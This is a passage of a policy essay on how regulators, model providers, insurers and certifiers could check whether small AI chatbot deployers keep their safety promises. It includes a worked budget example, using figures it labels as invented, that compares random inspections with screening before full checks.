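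Model providers could check many deployers at once because the requests already pass through their systems. A provider could, for example, search a health chatbot's replies for doses and warn the deployer. But it would first need to know that patients use the product, and most of the providers PIRG tried did not ask for this kind of information. Asking a few questions at sign-up and again each year would cost providers almost nothing.

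Insurers have a financial reason to find weak controls, since they pay when something goes wrong, but they are less likely to look closely at small customers. If the chatbot firm paid a premium of £1,000 a year, an insurer could not afford to spend £2,000 on an inspection, so it would rely on a questionnaire or a certificate. It might then check the answers only after a claim. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Cancellation penalises a firm for a false answer, but it would leave an injured patient with only a small, uninsured firm to sue.

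### AI certificates

Since 2025, an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has applied to companies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements include auditors' competence, impartiality and audit planning. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to approve. This should make certificates more consistent, but the deployer still chooses and pays the certifier, and the standard depends on accreditation bodies applying it properly. The Pentagon planned to rely on a similar standard for the Cyber AB, and the DoD Inspector General objected that this would not ensure that anyone carried out the checks on assessors.

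AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Certification combines a review of a company's safeguards with tests that try to make the agent misbehave. This suits a chatbot better than an audit of management routines alone would. But the standard's publisher gains both from insuring agents and from wide use of the standard, so a buyer should ask who ran the tests and which ones the agent failed.

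| Option | What it verifies | Cost for a firm of twelve | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot checks with penalties | Whether selected controls operated | Staff time, plus any levy | Regulator or all deployers |
| Self-assessed tier | That a director signed acceptable answers | £440 for Cyber Essentials | Deployer |
| Tested tier | Settings on a sample of systems | £1,600 for Cyber Essentials Plus | Deployer |
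| Public test suite | The chatbot's replies | About £100 a year in the example above | Taxpayers or all deployers |
| Model provider's checks | Requests and replies that the provider can see | No separate fee | Provider, and deployers through its prices |
| Insurer's checks | Mostly the deployer's answers | Part of the premium | Deployer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management routines and a sample of records | Individual quote | Deployer |
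| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards and the agent's behaviour under test | Individual quote | Deployer |

Only spot checks, or certification audits that sample the right records, would show whether staff at the chatbot firm review flagged conversations. The public test suite is the cheapest way to check the dosage claim. A sensible scheme would probably run cheap tests on every deployer and reserve the expensive checks for a few.

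### A budget for 1,000 deployers

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms like the chatbot firm and has £200,000 a year to check them, or £200 per firm. The figures in this example are invented, though the price of a full check is close to what a small company pays for Cyber Essentials Plus.

- A full check of a firm's review log costs £2,000.
- At 200 of the 1,000 firms, nobody does the promised reviews.
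- A full check at one of those 200 firms exposes the failure 90% of the time.
- The penalty is £10,000.

With random checks alone, the regulator can visit 100 firms, so each firm has a 10% chance of a visit. On average, 20 of the 100 will have paper-only policies, and the regulator will catch 18 of them. A paper-only firm's expected penalty is the chance of a visit, times the chance that the visit exposes it, times the fine:

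0.10 × 0.90 × £10,000 = £900 a year.

The reviews cost more than that. Forty flagged conversations a week, at five minutes each, take about 173 hours a year, or £4,300 at £25 an hour. A founder who cared only about money would skip the reviews and risk the fine. The fine would have to be about £48,000 for the expected cost of cheating to match the cost of the reviews.

The regulator could instead spend £50 per firm on a quick screening. It might run an automatic safety test, plant one worrying conversation and ask for last week's review log. Suppose the screening flags 60% of the paper-only firms and 10% of the sound ones. That would be 200 firms, 120 of which have paper-only policies. The remaining £150,000 pays for 75 full checks. The regulator does 60 at randomly chosen flagged firms and 15 at randomly chosen firms that passed.

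| Result in an average year | Random checks only | Screening first |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks | 100 | 75 |
| Paper-only firms caught | 18 | 34 |
| Chance that a paper-only firm is caught | 9% | 17% |
| Expected penalty for a paper-only firm | £900 | £1,700 |
| Penalty needed to match the cost of reviews | £48,000 | £26,000 |
| Sound firms that undergo a full check | 80 | 38 |

Screening nearly doubles the number of paper-only firms caught and halves the number of sound firms that must undergo a full check. It raises a paper-only firm's chance of being caught at least once in three years from about 25% to 43%.

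These gains depend on the screening flagging paper-only firms more often than sound ones. If it flagged both equally often, the regulator would catch only 13 or 14 paper-only firms a year, fewer than with random checks alone. A deceitful founder who learned to pass the screening would face an expected penalty of only about £170. The 15 checks at firms that passed are worth their cost because the regulator can use them to find out what the screening misses.

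The fines needed to make reviews worthwhile for a firm may be more than the law allows or the firm can pay. The EU's AI Act would cap the fine for poor oversight at €30,000 for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, and Colorado's sixty-day period for fixing violations would usually reduce the expected penalty to zero. A regulator could instead publish the results. If three clinics worth £10,000 a year each then left, the firm would lose more than the £26,000 needed to make the reviews worthwhile.

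Few founders do this arithmetic, and many would keep their promises without any threat. Others stop the reviews because they are short of staff, and a fine would leave them with less money to hire someone. For those firms, a first failed check could lead to advice and a second visit, with a penalty only if they lied or failed again.

### The burden on small firms

Any fixed fee is a greater burden for a small firm. The basic Cyber Essentials fee is about £37 per employee for a firm of twelve. A company with 250 or more employees pays £600, which is at most £2.40 per employee. Staff time spent finding records may cost the small firm more than the fee. If checks are too expensive, careful small firms may leave the market to larger competitors that are no safer.

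In the California study, inspected companies did not lose jobs or sales, which is some reassurance. But those companies had at least ten employees, and the state paid for the inspections. A scheme can likewise limit the burden by paying for full checks from a common fund and charging larger deployers more. The UK has also funded support towards Cyber Essentials for 554 small organisations in at-risk sectors such as charities and law.

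A scheme can save more by skipping the full check for products that can do little harm. A chatbot that only books appointments may need just the automatic test, while one that patients ask about insulin warrants a full check even if its maker has three employees, because a wrong dose is as dangerous from a small firm as from a large one. A firm that cannot afford the control, or proof that it works, can offer a narrower product that needs neither.

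### Would firms promise less?

If a false claim can bring a £26,000 penalty, a lawyer may advise the founder to delete the claim. The policy would then say only that the firm "takes safety seriously", which nobody can test. Careful firms might also delete promises they keep, for fear that a single late review would lead to a penalty.

Some of this would be an improvement, since a clinic that isn't promised daily review knows it has to ask about it. But firms that write less would also have fewer written rules to rely on when staff change.

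Fixed questions largely prevent firms from leaving out awkward subjects. Every applicant for Cyber Essentials, for example, answers the same ones. AI deployers could answer a similar set, such as "What share of flagged conversations did staff review within one working day last month?" A firm should be penalized for falsely answering 100%, but not for truthfully answering 80%. A firm that finds and reports its own lapse could also receive a smaller penalty, as under the EPA's policy on self-reported violations.

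Since April 2026, the director who signs for Cyber Essentials has had to accept responsibility for maintaining the controls for the full year of the certificate. That is a demanding promise for a firm of twelve, where the controls may change when one person leaves. It would be fairer to require the founder to report a lapse within a set time, so that she could keep her word even if her support lead resigned.

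### What providers stand to gain

A model provider is paid for each request, so it loses revenue when it cuts off a careless deployer. It may also sell a product that competes with the deployer's, and could use safety checks as an excuse to restrict a rival or learn about the rival's business. OpenAI did suspend the maker of the talking bear, but only after PIRG tested the toy.

A scheme can still use providers' records without having providers judge whether their customers pass. With a deployer's permission, the provider could give an assessor the dates, request counts and model versions for the account, in a standard form and for every customer that asks. The assessor could then compare these records with the deployer's own log.
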